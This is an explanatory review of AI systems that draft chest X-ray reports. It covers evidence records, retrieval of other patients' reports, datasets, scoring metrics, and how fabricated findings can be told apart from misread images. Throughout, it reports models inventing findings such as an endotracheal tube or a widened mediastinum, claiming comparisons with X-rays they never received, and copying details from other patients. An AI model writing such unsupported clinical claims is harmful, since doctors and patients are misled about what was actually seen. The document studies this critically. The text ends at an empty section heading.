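# Does Explicit Evidence Reduce Fabricated Findings in AI Chest X-ray Reports, and How Is Fabrication Told Apart from Perception Error?

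## How AI drafts chest X-ray reports and where evidence enters

Automated radiology report generation uses software to draft the written report on a medical image. Much of the work concerns chest X-rays, for which hospitals have released hundreds of thousands of images with the radiologists' reports. The drafts read fluently, but some contain findings that the image does not show, such as a tube or fluid around a lung. Developers try to prevent this by giving the system explicit evidence to write from, such as the output of an image classifier or the reports of similar patients. To judge whether that works, evaluators need to tell an invented finding from a misread image. How well they can do so depends on how the system is built and what they compare its drafts with.

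### What a report contains

A chest X-ray report usually gives the type of exam, the reason the doctor ordered it, and any earlier images the radiologist compared it with. The findings section goes through the lungs, heart, bones and any tubes or wires, and the impression sums up what matters, often with a likely diagnosis. *How to Read Your Chest X-ray Report*, a patient guide on the website RadiologyInfo, gives this sample from a findings section: "Lungs are clear. No pneumothorax or pleural effusion." A pneumothorax is air that has leaked into the space between the lung and the chest wall, and a pleural effusion is fluid in that space.

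Much of that sample describes what is absent, which is normal practice. *Components of a Radiology Report*, a teaching sheet from Brigham and Women's Hospital, calls for "pertinent positive and negative findings". The negatives answer the ordering doctor's question. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Pragmatic Radiology Report Generation*, measured how these negatives vary with the stated reason for the exam in MIMIC-CXR, a large collection from a Boston hospital. Among reports that did not affirm a pneumothorax, 42.7% explicitly denied one when the stated reason mentioned the condition, compared with 9.1% when it did not. For pneumonia, the figures were 25.0% and 8.9%.

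"No pneumothorax" is therefore a clinical claim, and a wrong one could leave a collapsing lung untreated. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) shows that reports in the same collection deny a pneumothorax in 18.6% of studies and affirm one in 4.1%. A system that always printed the denial would usually be correct without using the image, so a high share of true sentences is weak evidence that a system has read the X-ray.

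### One model, or tools and a writer

In the simpler design, a single vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and writes text, produces the whole report. Its image encoder turns the X-ray into a sequence of numerical vectors. Its language model then writes the report piece by piece, basing each choice on the vectors, the instruction and the words already written. Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*, give Flamingo-CXR, LLaVA-Rad and MedGemma as examples. Developers typically train such a model first to reproduce radiologists' reports, then with rewards for clinical accuracy. The design leaves no intermediate record, so if the draft mentions an effusion, a reader cannot look up whether the encoder detected something at the base of the lung or the language model added a phrase that often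 comes next in such reports.

In the other design, separate programs read the image and a language model writes the report from their output. The system is called a pipeline if the steps run in a fixed order, and an agent if the language model chooses which tools to call. Qi, Bu and colleagues (2026) built the agent *EviAgent* around Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model that plans the work and may call tools for up to ten rounds. One tool, a classifier, returns a list of conditions. Others identify the direction of the X-ray beam, draw a box around a named condition, or trace the outline of an organ.

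The agent also retrieves past cases. For each of fourteen conditions, Qi and colleagues stored 50 images from the MIMIC-CXR training set with their reports. The system turns the new image and a suspected condition into a vector *q*, compares it with each stored vector *v* by cosine similarity, *q·v* / (‖*q*‖‖*v*‖), and passes on the four closest reports. The same Qwen model then condenses everything into a list of evidence and writes the report from that list. All the explicit material the model receives for writing makes up its evidence record, which a reader can inspect afterwards.

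Qi and colleagues compare the two designs on one intensive-care X-ray from MIMIC-CXR. The radiologist had reported extensive opacities (abnormal whitish areas) in both lungs, effusions (fluid around the lungs) on both sides, an enlarged heart, and atelectasis (partial collapse of lung tissue) at the base, all unchanged from the previous X-ray. Without the tools, GPT-5.1, a general model that OpenAI released in 2025, described the opacities and a mildly enlarged heart, wrote that small effusions could not be excluded, and left out the atelectasis. A reader can't tell from the draft whether the encoder missed the collapse or the language model omitted it.

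EviAgent's classifier listed the effusion, the enlarged heart, the opacity, the atelectasis and the support devices, and the box-drawing tool placed the effusion on both sides, larger on the right. The report included all of these findings. It also stated that the mediastinum, the central compartment of the chest, was widened, which appears in neither the published tool outputs nor the radiologist's report. The phrase could have come from a retrieved report, since the published log only summarizes what retrieval supplied. The planner also received the image at the start and may have inferred the widening from it. Or EviAgent may have added the phrase simply because it had just written "cardiomegaly". The mediastinum may even have been wide, and the radiologist may not have thought it worth recording.

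In a second case from the same paper, the tools themselves made errors. The radiologist described streaky opacities at both lung bases and mild congestion of the blood vessels. The box-drawing tool marked an opacity on the left only, the classifier returned edema (fluid in the lung tissue), and the draft repeated both. Because retrieval searches by suspected condition, the wrong label also led the system to fetch material on pulmonary edema, which was unlikely to correct the mistake. *Agentic AI and Large Language Models in Radiology* (Salehi, Singh and colleagues, 2025) notes that a vision-language model can err while analyzing the image or while generating the text. Retrieval is another step where errors can enter.

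Explicit evidence takes three main forms. Retrieved reports are radiologists' reports on other patients whose images look similar. They are particularly risky because every detail in them describes a different patient. Tool outputs are results from image-reading programs about the current patient, such as a list of conditions or a measurement. Cited regions are marked areas of the image that individual sentences in the report must refer to.

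### The usual test material

MIMIC-CXR is the largest of the three collections that recur in this research. *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) describes 377,110 images from 227,835 studies, where a study is the set of images that one report covers. All 65,379 patients had come to the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center between 2011 and 2016. *CheXpert Plus* (Chambon, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2024) pairs 223,228 images from Stanford with 187,711 reports. Almost all of those reports have an impression, but only 47,328 have a findings section, the part that systems most often have to generate. IU X-ray, from Indiana, is far smaller, with 7,470 images and 3,955 reports in its final version, according to the literature review *Automatic captioning for medical imaging (MIC)*.

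The collections differ in how much disease they contain. *RadMatch* (2026) found an average of 0.65 significant findings per reference report in IU X-ray and 2.9 in MIMIC-CXR. Papers also use the name "MIMIC-CXR test set" for different samples. The official split has 3,269 studies, but Qi and colleagues used 2,347 reports, and *CCD* (2025) used the 2,461 studies that had a frontal view and a findings section. Error rates from two papers may therefore describe different patients.

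To illustrate the basic measures, suppose that 20 of 100 X-rays show a pleural effusion, and that a system reports one in 25 of its drafts and is right in 15 of them.

- Precision is the share of its positive statements that are correct: 15/25 = 0.60.
- Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of real effusions that it reports: 15/20 = 0.75.
- Specificity is the share of effusion-free images in which it reports none: 70/80 = 0.875.
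- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67.

F1 is a poor guide to false findings because it can rise even when a system produces more of them. A second system that catches 19 of the 20 effusions and adds 15 false ones scores 0.70, higher than the first, although it reports 50% more false effusions. Precision depends on how common the condition is. If only 4 of the 100 images showed an effusion, the first system, with the same recall and specificity, would report 3 effusions correctly and 12 falsely. Its precision would fall to 0.20 with no change in its ability to read an X-ray.

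Researchers usually compute these measures over fourteen labels from CheXpert, the Stanford image collection that preceded CheXpert Plus. The table shows how often MIMIC-CXR reports affirm and deny each label, which Johnson and colleagues counted with two rule-based programs. The last column shows how well CheXbert, a later program, identifies each label from a report's text.

| Label | Meaning | Affirmed | Denied | CheXbert F1 |
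|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | partial collapse of lung tissue | 19.8% | 0.4% | 0.940 |
| Cardiomegaly | enlarged heart | 17.2% | 7.0% | 0.815 |
| Consolidation | air spaces filled with fluid or other material | 4.6% | 3.5% | 0.877 |
| Edema | fluid in the lung tissue | 11.6% | 11.1% | 0.881 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | widened outline of the heart and great vessels | 3.1% | 2.3% | 0.713 |
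| Fracture | broken bone | 1.7% | 0.4% | 0.791 |
| Lung lesion | nodule or mass | 2.7% | 0.4% | 0.664 |
| Lung opacity | abnormal whitish area in the lung | 22.3% | 1.3% | 0.741 |
| Pleural effusion | fluid around the lung | 23.3% | 11.9% | 0.919 |
| Pleural other | other changes in the lung's lining | 0.9% | 0.1% | 0.534 |
| Pneumonia | lung infection | 6.9% | 10.6% | 0.835 |
| Pneumothorax | air around the lung | 4.1% | 18.6% | 0.928 |
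| Support devices | tubes, lines, pacemakers | 28.8% | 1.3% | 0.888 |
| No finding | nothing abnormal | 33.0% | – | 0.640 |

Smit, Jain and colleagues (2020) trained CheXbert, a language model, first on the output of an older rule-based labeler and then on 1,000 reports that radiologists had labeled by hand. CheXbert labels each condition positive, negative, uncertain or blank, where blank means that the report does not mention it, except that "No finding" can only be positive or blank. On 687 MIMIC-CXR reports, its average F1 was 0.798, compared with 0.743 for the older labeler and 0.805 for a radiologist.

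To score an AI draft, researchers run CheXbert on the draft and on the radiologist's report and compare the two sets of labels. CheXbert does not use the image. Its labels cover fourteen categories but not side or size, so the comparison counts an effusion in the wrong lung as correct and misses invented findings outside those categories.

### The reference report as a record of the image

These scores are calculated using the radiologist's original report, the reference report, as the truth about the image. But the radiologist wrote it for a colleague treating the patient and left things out. Kobayashi and colleagues compared CheXpert reports with radiologists' own annotations of the images. The reports had omitted 16 of 142 pleural effusions (11.3%), 21 of 55 cases of atelectasis (38.2%) and 14 of 32 enlarged hearts (43.8%). The samples are small, but such omissions are a serious problem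 for scoring because an AI draft that correctly names one of the omitted effusions counts as wrong.

Radiologists omit some findings deliberately. Jain, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) explain in *VisualCheXbert* that intensive-care patients have repeated X-rays, and that radiologists do not consistently mention an enlarged heart unless something significant has changed. For *Analyzing Information Disparities across Modalities in Mortality Prediction*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) had a radiologist review 40 images alongside their reports. The radiologist found effusions, atelectasis, emphysema and breathing tubes that the reports did not state explicitly. The reports recorded many of the lung findings only as "stable findings".

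Reference reports also contain statements that the image alone could not support. The radiologists who wrote the MIMIC-CXR reports had access to the reason for the exam and the patient's earlier images. Nguyen and colleagues found that 52.6% of the training reports mention an earlier study. Such comparisons are uninferable content for a system that receives only the current image, but a model trained on these reports still learns to write "unchanged". The review *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering* describes one response to this problem, a version of the MIMIC-CXR reports called CXR-PRO that omits references to earlier exams.

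Jain and colleagues measured the combined effect on 500 CheXpert studies. Five radiologists labeled each image, and another radiologist labeled the report's impression without seeing the image. The average F1 between the two sets of labels ranged from 0.470 to 0.561, depending on how the researchers counted uncertain statements. In 101 studies, the image readers saw an enlarged heart that the report labels lacked. In 65, the report labels included a pleural effusion that the image readers did not mark, often because the reporting radiologist knew from earlier films that a trace of fluid remained. The averages somewhat overstate the disagreement, because report readers had to leave a broad category blank when a more specific one applied, and they never saw the findings section. But Chambon and colleagues found a similar gap in CheXpert Plus. The best automatic labels reached an F1 of 0.93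 against labels from radiologists who had read the reports, while no set of labels exceeded 0.44 against those from radiologists who had read the images.

Even the wording of the reference reports affects the scores. Jeong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Practice Matters*, used OpenAI's o3 to rewrite reference reports in other reporting styles. Radiologists checked 480 pairs of originals and rewrites and judged that 98.8% preserved the clinical interpretation. The researchers then compared nine report-writing models on MIMIC-CXR with RadCliQ-v1, a composite measure of similarity to the reference. Shortening the normal findings in the references was enough to move CheXOne from third place to first and Libra from first to second.

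Comparing an AI draft with the original report cannot show when the draft is right and the original is wrong. Radiologists can avoid this problem by judging both. In *RadRef* (2026), two radiologists marked false findings and omissions in 100 AI drafts and in the 100 original reports on the same MIMIC-CXR images.

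## What counts as a hallucination and what as a perception error

A false sentence in a draft report may come from a misread X-ray, a wrong tool result or a stock phrase. Papers use the word "hallucination" for all of these, but they disagree about what else it covers. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (Alshahrani and Behzad, 2026) includes missed findings, while *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Zou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) excludes them. A hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the researchers compared the draft with.

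### Three yardsticks

One way to identify hallucinations is to check whether the supplied image could show what the report describes. Nguyen and colleagues listed the kinds of radiology report content that depend on information outside the image: comparisons with earlier X-rays, past procedures, advice on further tests, and notes such as when the radiologist phoned the ordering doctor. A model that receives a single X-ray and writes any of these has produced uninferable content, however well it reads images. Nguyen and colleagues scored each model by the share of its drafts in which a keyword search found such content. The score needs no reference report, but it does not count an invented pneumothorax, because an X-ray can show one.

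Most benchmarks instead count a statement as a hallucination if it is false of the image or, in practice, if the reference report does not support it. *MedHEval* (2025) does this for 490 X-rays from the MIMIC-CXR test set. It labels the findings with CheXbert and scores them with CHAIR, a metric from image captioning that measures how many of the objects in a caption are missing from the picture. GPT-4 first deleted from the reference reports any findings that came from the patient's history. Otherwise, a false statement about the image could have been counted as correct because it matched a condition known only from the history.

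Zou and colleagues define a "visually irrelevant hallucination" as a statement about something visible that the image does not support. This includes wrong denials, such as "no focal consolidation" when part of the lung is consolidated, but excludes claims that cannot be checked from the image alone. Suppose a model receives one X-ray and writes that an effusion has grown since yesterday. Nguyen and colleagues count the claim of growth as a hallucination, but Zou and colleagues do not. Zou and colleagues would instead check whether the effusion exists, which Nguyen and colleagues' score does not measure.

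Neither yardstick shows how a false statement arose, so an evaluator also has to compare the draft with its evidence record. A draft is faithful if it agrees with the record, whether or not the record is true. Alshahrani and Behzad describe a similar idea from research on text summarization, where an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source and an extrinsic one adds something the source lacks. If a classifier reports only an effusion, "no effusion" in the draft is intrinsic and "rib fracture" is extrinsic. They consider these two categories too coarse for medical images because they leave out location and anatomy.

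### Sorting the findings in a draft

Every finding can be classified by whether it is true and whether it is in the evidence record. Let G be the set of findings in the generated report, E the set in the evidence record, and T the set of true findings. A∩B is the set of findings in both A and B, A∪B is the set in at least one of them, and A∖B is the set in A but not in B.

Suppose that a patient has an effusion, an enlarged heart, atelectasis and a tracheostomy tube, which is a breathing tube inserted through the neck. The tools get two of these right and add edema. The draft then mentions four findings:

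- T = {effusion, cardiomegaly, atelectasis, tracheostomy tube}
- E = {effusion, cardiomegaly, edema}
- G = {effusion, edema, pneumothorax, atelectasis}

| Category | Set | In the example | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and supported | G∩E∩T | effusion | tools and writer were both right |
| Inherited error | (G∩E)∖T | edema | the writer repeated a tool's mistake |
| Fabricated finding | G∖(E∪T) | pneumothorax | the writer added something false |
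| True but unsupported | (G∩T)∖E | atelectasis | the tools missed it and the writer supplied it |
| Dropped in writing | (E∩T)∖G | cardiomegaly | the tools found it and the writer left it out |
| Missed throughout | T∖(E∪G) | tracheostomy tube | neither the tools nor the writer reported it |
| False evidence discarded | E∖(G∪T) | none | the writer would have ignored a tool's mistake |

Two of the draft's four findings are true, so its precision is 0.5. That score treats the edema and the pneumothorax alike. If the tools had also reported the pneumothorax, the draft, its precision and its recall would be the same, but the pneumothorax would be an inherited error, and the developers would need to fix the tool before the writer. Checking whether an image could show each finding would reveal no error in either version, since a chest X-ray can show all four. Of these checks, only comparing the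 draft with the evidence record separates mistakes in writing from mistakes in reading the image.

The record alone can't separate fabrications from correct findings, though. It supports neither the pneumothorax nor the atelectasis, and only comparing them with the truth shows that the pneumothorax is fabricated and the atelectasis is correct. A system that penalized every unsupported statement would suppress the atelectasis too.

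The count of fabricated findings also depends on the size of the record. Four retrieved reports can add many findings about other patients to E. If the writer repeats one of them, it counts as inherited rather than fabricated, even though it is just as false. A developer could therefore lower the fabrication rate by supplying more text, without making any report more accurate. Any study that claims a lower fabrication rate needs to report inherited errors as well.

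Statements that a finding is absent are harder to categorize. A classifier typically lists only the conditions it has detected, so an evaluator has to decide whether a missing entry supports "no pneumothorax". Most sentences in a normal report are unsupported unless missing entries count as evidence, but counting them would let a tool that cannot detect fractures support "no fracture". A draft can also be faithful about a condition but unsupported about its location, as when it places an effusion on the right and the record lists only "effusion".

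The scheme has a more serious limit when the writer also receives the image. In the example, the writer may have mistaken a skin fold for the edge of a collapsed lung. The pneumothorax would then be a perception error, but the scheme would classify it as fabricated because no tool reported it. Likewise, the writer may have detected the atelectasis in the image, or inferred it because atelectasis often accompanies an effusion.

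A language model that writes the report without receiving the image avoids this problem. In a 2023 system by Nguyen and colleagues, an image classifier, ResNet-50, identified the positive conditions, and the language model LLaMA-7B wrote the impression from those conditions and the stated reason for the exam. Any finding LLaMA wrote that was not in its input could not have been its misreading of the X-ray. Nguyen and colleagues also suggest that LLaMA sometimes left out conditions listed in its prompt, which is an error in writing. Most newer systems also give the language model the image, which may help it correct the tools' mistakes but makes its own errors harder to explain.

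### Two published cases from EviAgent

Qi and colleagues published two draft reports from EviAgent, their tool-using agent. As an example of the distinction, the table compares each statement in these drafts with the evidence displayed beside the draft and with the radiologist's report.

| Case | Statement in the draft | Displayed evidence | Radiologist's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56122911 | opacities in both lungs | opacity, no side given | both lungs |
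| | opacities mainly in the lower zones | nothing | nothing |
| | effusions on both sides, larger on the right | the same | both sides, sizes not compared |
| | enlarged heart | the same | the same |
| | widened vascular pedicle | nothing | nothing |
| | widened mediastinum | nothing | nothing |
| | atelectasis, mainly at the right base | atelectasis, no location | atelectasis at the base, no side |
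| | devices for monitoring or ventilation | support devices | monitoring and support devices |
| 50239281 | opacity in the left lung | the same | opacities at both bases |
| | opacity consistent with edema | edema in both lungs | mild congestion of the blood vessels |
| | enlarged heart | the same | moderately enlarged |
| | central line | support devices, no type | not in the published excerpt |
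| | endotracheal tube | support devices, no type | tracheostomy tube |

In the draft for study 56122911, the main conditions are true and supported, and most of the unsupported statements are details. Besides the widened mediastinum, the draft describes a widened vascular pedicle, the band that the large vessels form above the heart. The pedicle is part of the mediastinum, so the two statements may come from one misreading or one guess. Counted separately, they would be two fabricated findings if the radiologist's report is complete and the retrieved reports did not mention them.

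The lower-zone opacities are more credible because GPT-5.1, which worked from the same image without the tools, also placed the opacities in the middle and lower zones. The image may well show them there, and EviAgent's writer may have used the image. Qi and colleagues describe the last step as conditioned strictly on the extracted evidence, but the displayed evidence does not account for the location of the opacities, the side of the atelectasis or the mediastinal finding.

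In study 50239281, EviAgent's draft repeated the left-sided opacity and edema reported by its tools. Qi and colleagues use this case to argue that a reader can trace EviAgent's errors to its tools, and they conclude that the discrepancy "is not a generative fabrication". The displayed evidence fits that conclusion for the edema, although EviAgent's writer added the claim that the edema explained the opacity.

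The argument does not cover the tubes. The classifier returned only "support devices", but the draft listed a central line (a catheter in a large vein) and an endotracheal tube (which enters the windpipe through the mouth or nose). According to the radiologist, the patient had a tracheostomy tube. On the evidence shown, the endotracheal tube is therefore a fabricated finding. The central line may be one too, but the published excerpt of the radiologist's report has gaps, so the full text may mention it.

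There are two other possible explanations. The log records that EviAgent retrieved material on support devices, but it doesn't include the text. If a retrieved report named an endotracheal tube, the error was copied from another patient's report. Or the language model may have seen a tube in the windpipe on the image and misnamed it. The full retrieved text could confirm or rule out copying, but it could not distinguish a misnamed tube from an invented one.

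Even the error about the opacity's side may not come from the tool. The tool's box for the opacity runs from 5% to 38% of the image's width, assuming the usual order of coordinates, which puts it on the left of the picture. Radiologists normally view a chest X-ray with the patient's right side on the left of the picture. The box around the heart fits that orientation, since it runs from 29% to 88% and leans toward the right of the picture. The opacity box therefore probably marks the patient's right lung. If the language model added the word "left" when it compiled the evidence list, it made the mistake while converting a box into words. The radiologist described opacities at both bases, so naming either side would have been half right, and comparing the draft with the radiologist's report would not have revealed the mix-up.

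### How radiologists divide their own errors

Radiologists commonly sort their own mistakes into perceptual errors, where the reader fails to notice a visible abnormality, and interpretive errors, where the reader notices it but draws the wrong conclusion, for example by taking a tumor for pneumonia. In research on AI reports, the term "perception error" covers both. In study 50239281, the box-drawing tool missed the opacity in one lung, which resembles a perceptual error, and the classifier treated mild congestion as edema, which resembles an interpretive one.

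This division has no obvious place for a fabricated finding, because it covers errors made while describing the image. The nearest human equivalent is probably a stock sentence that a radiologist forgot to delete from a reporting template. Evaluations of AI reports can score hallucination separately, as Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) did in *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*. Three thoracic radiologists rated it alongside RADPEER, a scale on which radiologists grade disagreements with one another's readings.

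### HalluCXR, a large count against report labels

Without an evidence record, researchers cannot tell invention from misreading, even with a very large number of outputs. *HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) tested six models on 856 frontal X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. Each model received three prompts per image: describe all the findings, say whether one named finding is present, and give a differential diagnosis (a list of possible explanations). Wang and Li checked the resulting 15,408 outputs for eight types of error.

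| Type | Definition | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | a finding that the ground truth lacks | 22,560 |
| Omission | a true finding left out | 13,542 |
| Spatial error | wrong side or location | 1,299 |
| Severity distortion | a finding overstated or understated | 1,888 |
| Reasoning error | a wrong clinical inference | 2,921 |
| Template overfitting | generic stock text | 1,218 |
| Self-contradiction | statements that conflict with one another | 149 |
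| Detail fabrication | invented specific details | 1,311 |

The ground truth was the radiologists' reports and twelve CheXpert labels taken from them. "Fabrication" here is therefore broader than in the scheme above. It includes every misread image and any correct finding that the radiologist did not write down.

The main result is that 61.9% to 82.3% of outputs contained a hallucination, depending on the model. A program calculated these rates by searching the outputs for keywords, allowing for negation, and comparing the findings with the twelve labels. It counted both omissions and false findings as hallucinations. Qwen2-VL, an open model from 2024, had the highest rate, and BiomedCLIP, from 2023, had the lowest.

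BiomedCLIP measures how closely an image matches each label and returns the labels that score above a threshold, without writing any text. Every false finding it reports is therefore a perception error, yet Wang and Li attribute 1,794 fabrications to it. Its overall rate is low partly because more than half of its errors were omissions.

Results on the 153 X-rays with no positive label are easier to interpret, since a model cannot omit a finding when there is none. The share of outputs with false findings on these images was 7.6% for BiomedCLIP, 43.4% for Qwen2-VL, 54.0% for GPT-5.1, 69.3% for LLaVA-NeXT, 70.8% for InternVL2 and 89.1% for Gemini 3 Flash. Qwen2-VL, the worst model overall, had the second-lowest rate here. It tended to answer "no" when asked about a specific finding, so many of its errors on the other images were probably omissions.

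The prompt affected hallucination rates at least as much as the model did. When asked for a differential diagnosis, the five text-writing models hallucinated in 96.5% to 98.8% of their outputs. Wang and Li acknowledge that asking for possible diagnoses encourages a model to name conditions that are not there. Rates ranged from 20.8% to 65.0% on the yes-or-no question. On the request to describe all the findings, which is the closest to report writing, they ranged from 81.7% for LLaVA-NeXT to 97.2% for InternVL2.

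Keyword matching can find only fabrications and omissions, so a Gemini model acted as judge for the other six types and for severity. It received the labels, the radiologist's report and the output, but not the image. Two co-authors with training in clinical informatics had annotated a sample by hand, and Wang and Li compared the judge with them on 210 outputs. The judge correctly flagged 171 hallucinated outputs, missed 1, wrongly flagged 34 clean ones and correctly cleared 4. With TP for correct flags, FP for false ones and FN for misses, this gives

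F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 342 / 377 = 0.907.

The judge's high F1 score is weak evidence of accuracy because 172 of the 210 outputs contained a hallucination. A program that always answered "hallucination" would be right about those 172 and wrong about the 38 clean ones, for an F1 of 344 / 382 = 0.901. The judge cleared only 4 of the 38 clean outputs, a specificity of about 11%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.150. Wang and Li regard the low kappa as an artifact of how common hallucinations were in the sample. The estimate is imprecise because there were so few clean outputs, but clearing 4 of 38 does not show that the judge can recognize a clean report.

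The keyword program agreed much better with the annotators, with an F1 of 0.959 and a kappa of 0.870, so the overall rates are more trustworthy than the counts of the six subtler types. These rates still measure disagreement with report labels, and neither the program nor the judge had any record of what the models detected in the image before writing.

### Comparisons with X-rays the model never received

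Invented comparisons with earlier X-rays are the clearest form of fabrication, because misreading cannot explain them. If a model receives a single X-ray and writes that an effusion has grown, there was no earlier image to misread. Some invented comparisons will be true by luck. The radiologist in study 56122911 described the opacities as unchanged, so a draft that guessed the same would have matched the report. Such a guess is true but unsupported, and it still misleads, because a doctor will assume that somebody compared two X-rays.

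*Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (2025) includes example drafts from a trained version of MedGemma-4B, a medical model from Google. One draft reports an "interval increase" in effusions on both sides, persistent atelectasis and a stable enlarged heart, although the model had received no earlier study. The note on this draft lists "interval increase" and "persistent" as hallucinations but not "stable", which also implies a comparison. The note on another draft lists "new" as possibly acceptable because it can mean "acute". With wording this ambiguous, two careful evaluators could easily count different numbers of hallucinations in the same draft.

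Models learn comparison phrases such as "unchanged" from their training reports. Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022), in *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, searched MIMIC-CXR for 18 keywords, including "unchanged", "stable" and "previous", and found at least one in 76.3% of the reports. Nguyen and colleagues found only 52.6% with their own keywords, perhaps because "change" also occurs in phrases like "degenerative changes", which don't compare images. Since a single image gives little indication of whether anything has changed, a model trained on such reports mostly learns how often these words occur and which words surround them.

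The obvious remedy is to remove comparisons from the training text. Ramesh and colleagues edited 103 reports by hand and used them to train a language model to mark each word as "keep" or "remove". This reduced the number of keywords across the whole collection from 259,376 to 82,074. Deletion can also remove clinical content. For example, "Heart size is stable" has to become a statement about whether the heart is enlarged, which can't be determined from the words alone. Some edited sentences lost their verbs, leaving fragments such as "The cardiomediastinal and hilar contours."

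Ramesh and colleagues then used the cleaned text to retrain CXR-RePaiR, a system that assembles reports from sentences in past ones. They described far fewer invented comparisons but did not publish a rate. Nguyen and colleagues later found some kind of uninferable content in 51.8% of the retrained system's drafts, compared with 75.6% for the original. In such a system, each invented comparison is a sentence copied from another patient's report. It is an inherited error when measured against the retrieved text, although no X-ray of the current patient could have supported it.

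Deleting whole sentences had a stronger effect. *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (2023) found references to earlier studies in 43.0% of the drafts from the RadTex model. After all sentences with such references were removed from the training reports, these hallucinations fell by 99.8%, while F1 on the CheXpert labels fell by 4.0%. The same pattern-matching program found the references in the drafts and chose the sentences to delete. If it also did the final count, any wording it missed would have stayed in the training reports and gone uncounted in the drafts.

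Nguyen and colleagues had the language model Flan-T5 rewrite sentences instead, so that "new large right pneumothorax" became "large right pneumothorax". When LLaMA was given the stated reason for the exam as input, training it on the rewritten reports rather than the originals lowered the share of its drafts with uninferable content from 32.2% to 18.5%. F1 on the five most common conditions rose from 0.404 to 0.427, so rewriting need not reduce accuracy. However, comparisons with earlier studies remained in 30.5% of the rewritten reports, and one published example of a rewritten sentence still describes lung volumes as "slightly improved".

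The researchers believe that some of the remaining comparisons came from the stated reason for the exam, which sometimes mentions an earlier study or procedure. When they trained LLaMA on cleaned reports without that reason, only 12.8% of its drafts had uninferable content. Their keyword measure counts a repeated mention of an earlier study as a hallucination. If the evidence record is the standard instead, the mention is supported, and only the claim about what has changed since then may be invented.

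In *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that cleaning comparisons out of the training reports has a permanent drawback. A model that was never trained on comparisons cannot write one when a doctor does supply the earlier X-ray. Their method leaves the trained model unchanged and adjusts its internal activity while it generates a report, so a user can switch the intervention off.

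Li and colleagues start from pairs of reports on the same image, one with its comparisons and one without. They run both through the model and subtract one set of internal activations from the other, which gives a direction associated with comparison language. That direction also carries clinical content, since "worsened" tends to accompany particular diseases. To separate the two, they use a language model to sort the findings into classes such as improved, worsened and unchanged. They then compute the main direction for each class, make these directions perpendicular to one another, and average them into a single vector *v*. They expect the clinical content to cancel out and the shared style to remain. The perpendicular step seems inconsistent with that aim, because it removes from each later direction whatever it shares with the earlier ones.

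While the model writes, its activation *h* is replaced by

*h′* = ‖*h*‖ · norm(*h*/‖*h*‖ + λ*v*),

where norm scales a vector to length one and a negative λ pushes the activation away from comparison language. The length of *h* does not change.

On 1,000 MIMIC-CXR cases, the best setting for the model BiomedGPT lowered the average score from a classifier that detects comparisons from 0.237 to 0.189. The score is a predicted probability, not the share of drafts with an invented comparison. The share of words in comparison phrases barely changed, from 0.81% to 0.79%. A separate keyword count fell more clearly, from 0.22 to 0.16 sentences per report. On CheXpert Plus, the setting with the lowest classifier score increased the share of comparison words from 15.8% to 17.2%. The measures agreed best on IU X-ray, where the classifier score fell from 0.198 to 0.124 and the share of comparison words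 fell from 16.6% to 12.0%.

Li and colleagues also report that the average F1 over the CheXpert labels on MIMIC-CXR rose from 0.224 to 0.321, and they take this as evidence that the method removes comparisons without harming clinical content. But another variant raised F1 to 0.295 while leaving both the classifier's score and the share of comparison words unchanged. Most of the improvement may therefore come from something other than suppressing comparisons.

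The method did not work on the other two models. On a smaller model with a two-layer text decoder, it raised the classifier's score from 0.270 to 0.290. It had no effect on LLaVA-Med. Li and colleagues attribute this to how LLaVA-Med feeds image information to its language model, but its drafts already contained almost no comparison phrases, so there was little to suppress.

Their published examples also show that steering changed more than comparisons. In one, the original draft called an effusion larger and an enlarged heart chronic, and gave the position of pacemaker leads. The steered draft kept the effusions and edema but left out the enlarged heart and the leads. In another, steering removed "unchanged" and "interval progression" and changed the effusions from large to small, which agreed with the radiologist. It also removed the edema, which the radiologist had reported, and changed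 the stated location of a catheter tip from one vein to another.

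## Comparisons of report generation with and without retrieved reports

Developers supply retrieved reports in the hope that the writing model will guess less when it has good wording from a comparable case, but the model may also copy findings that only the other patient has. The clearest test changes only the retrieved text and keeps the X-ray and the writing model the same. Few studies do this, and several claim fewer hallucinations without having counted them.

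### How retrieval works

A typical system retrieves cases much as EviAgent does, but uses only the image. It turns the new X-ray into a vector, ranks the stored cases by cosine similarity, and adds the reports from the closest few to the prompt of the model that writes the new report. Many systems compute the vectors with BiomedCLIP, a model trained on 15 million scientific images and their captions.

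*LaB-RAG* (Song, Subramanyam and colleagues, 2024) adds a filter that discards every past case whose CheXpert labels differ from those that small classifiers predict for the new image. The system passes the five most similar remaining reports and the predicted labels to Mistral-7B, an open language model. Mistral never receives the X-ray, so every detail beyond those labels comes from another patient's report or from Mistral. In one published example, the patient had a catheter that enters through the right arm, but the draft described one that enters through the neck, with its tip lower down. CheXbert labels both as support devices, so the draft scored a perfect F1.

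Other developers retrieve smaller pieces of text, such as single phrases, to avoid bringing in unrelated details.

### Systems whose developers report fewer hallucinations

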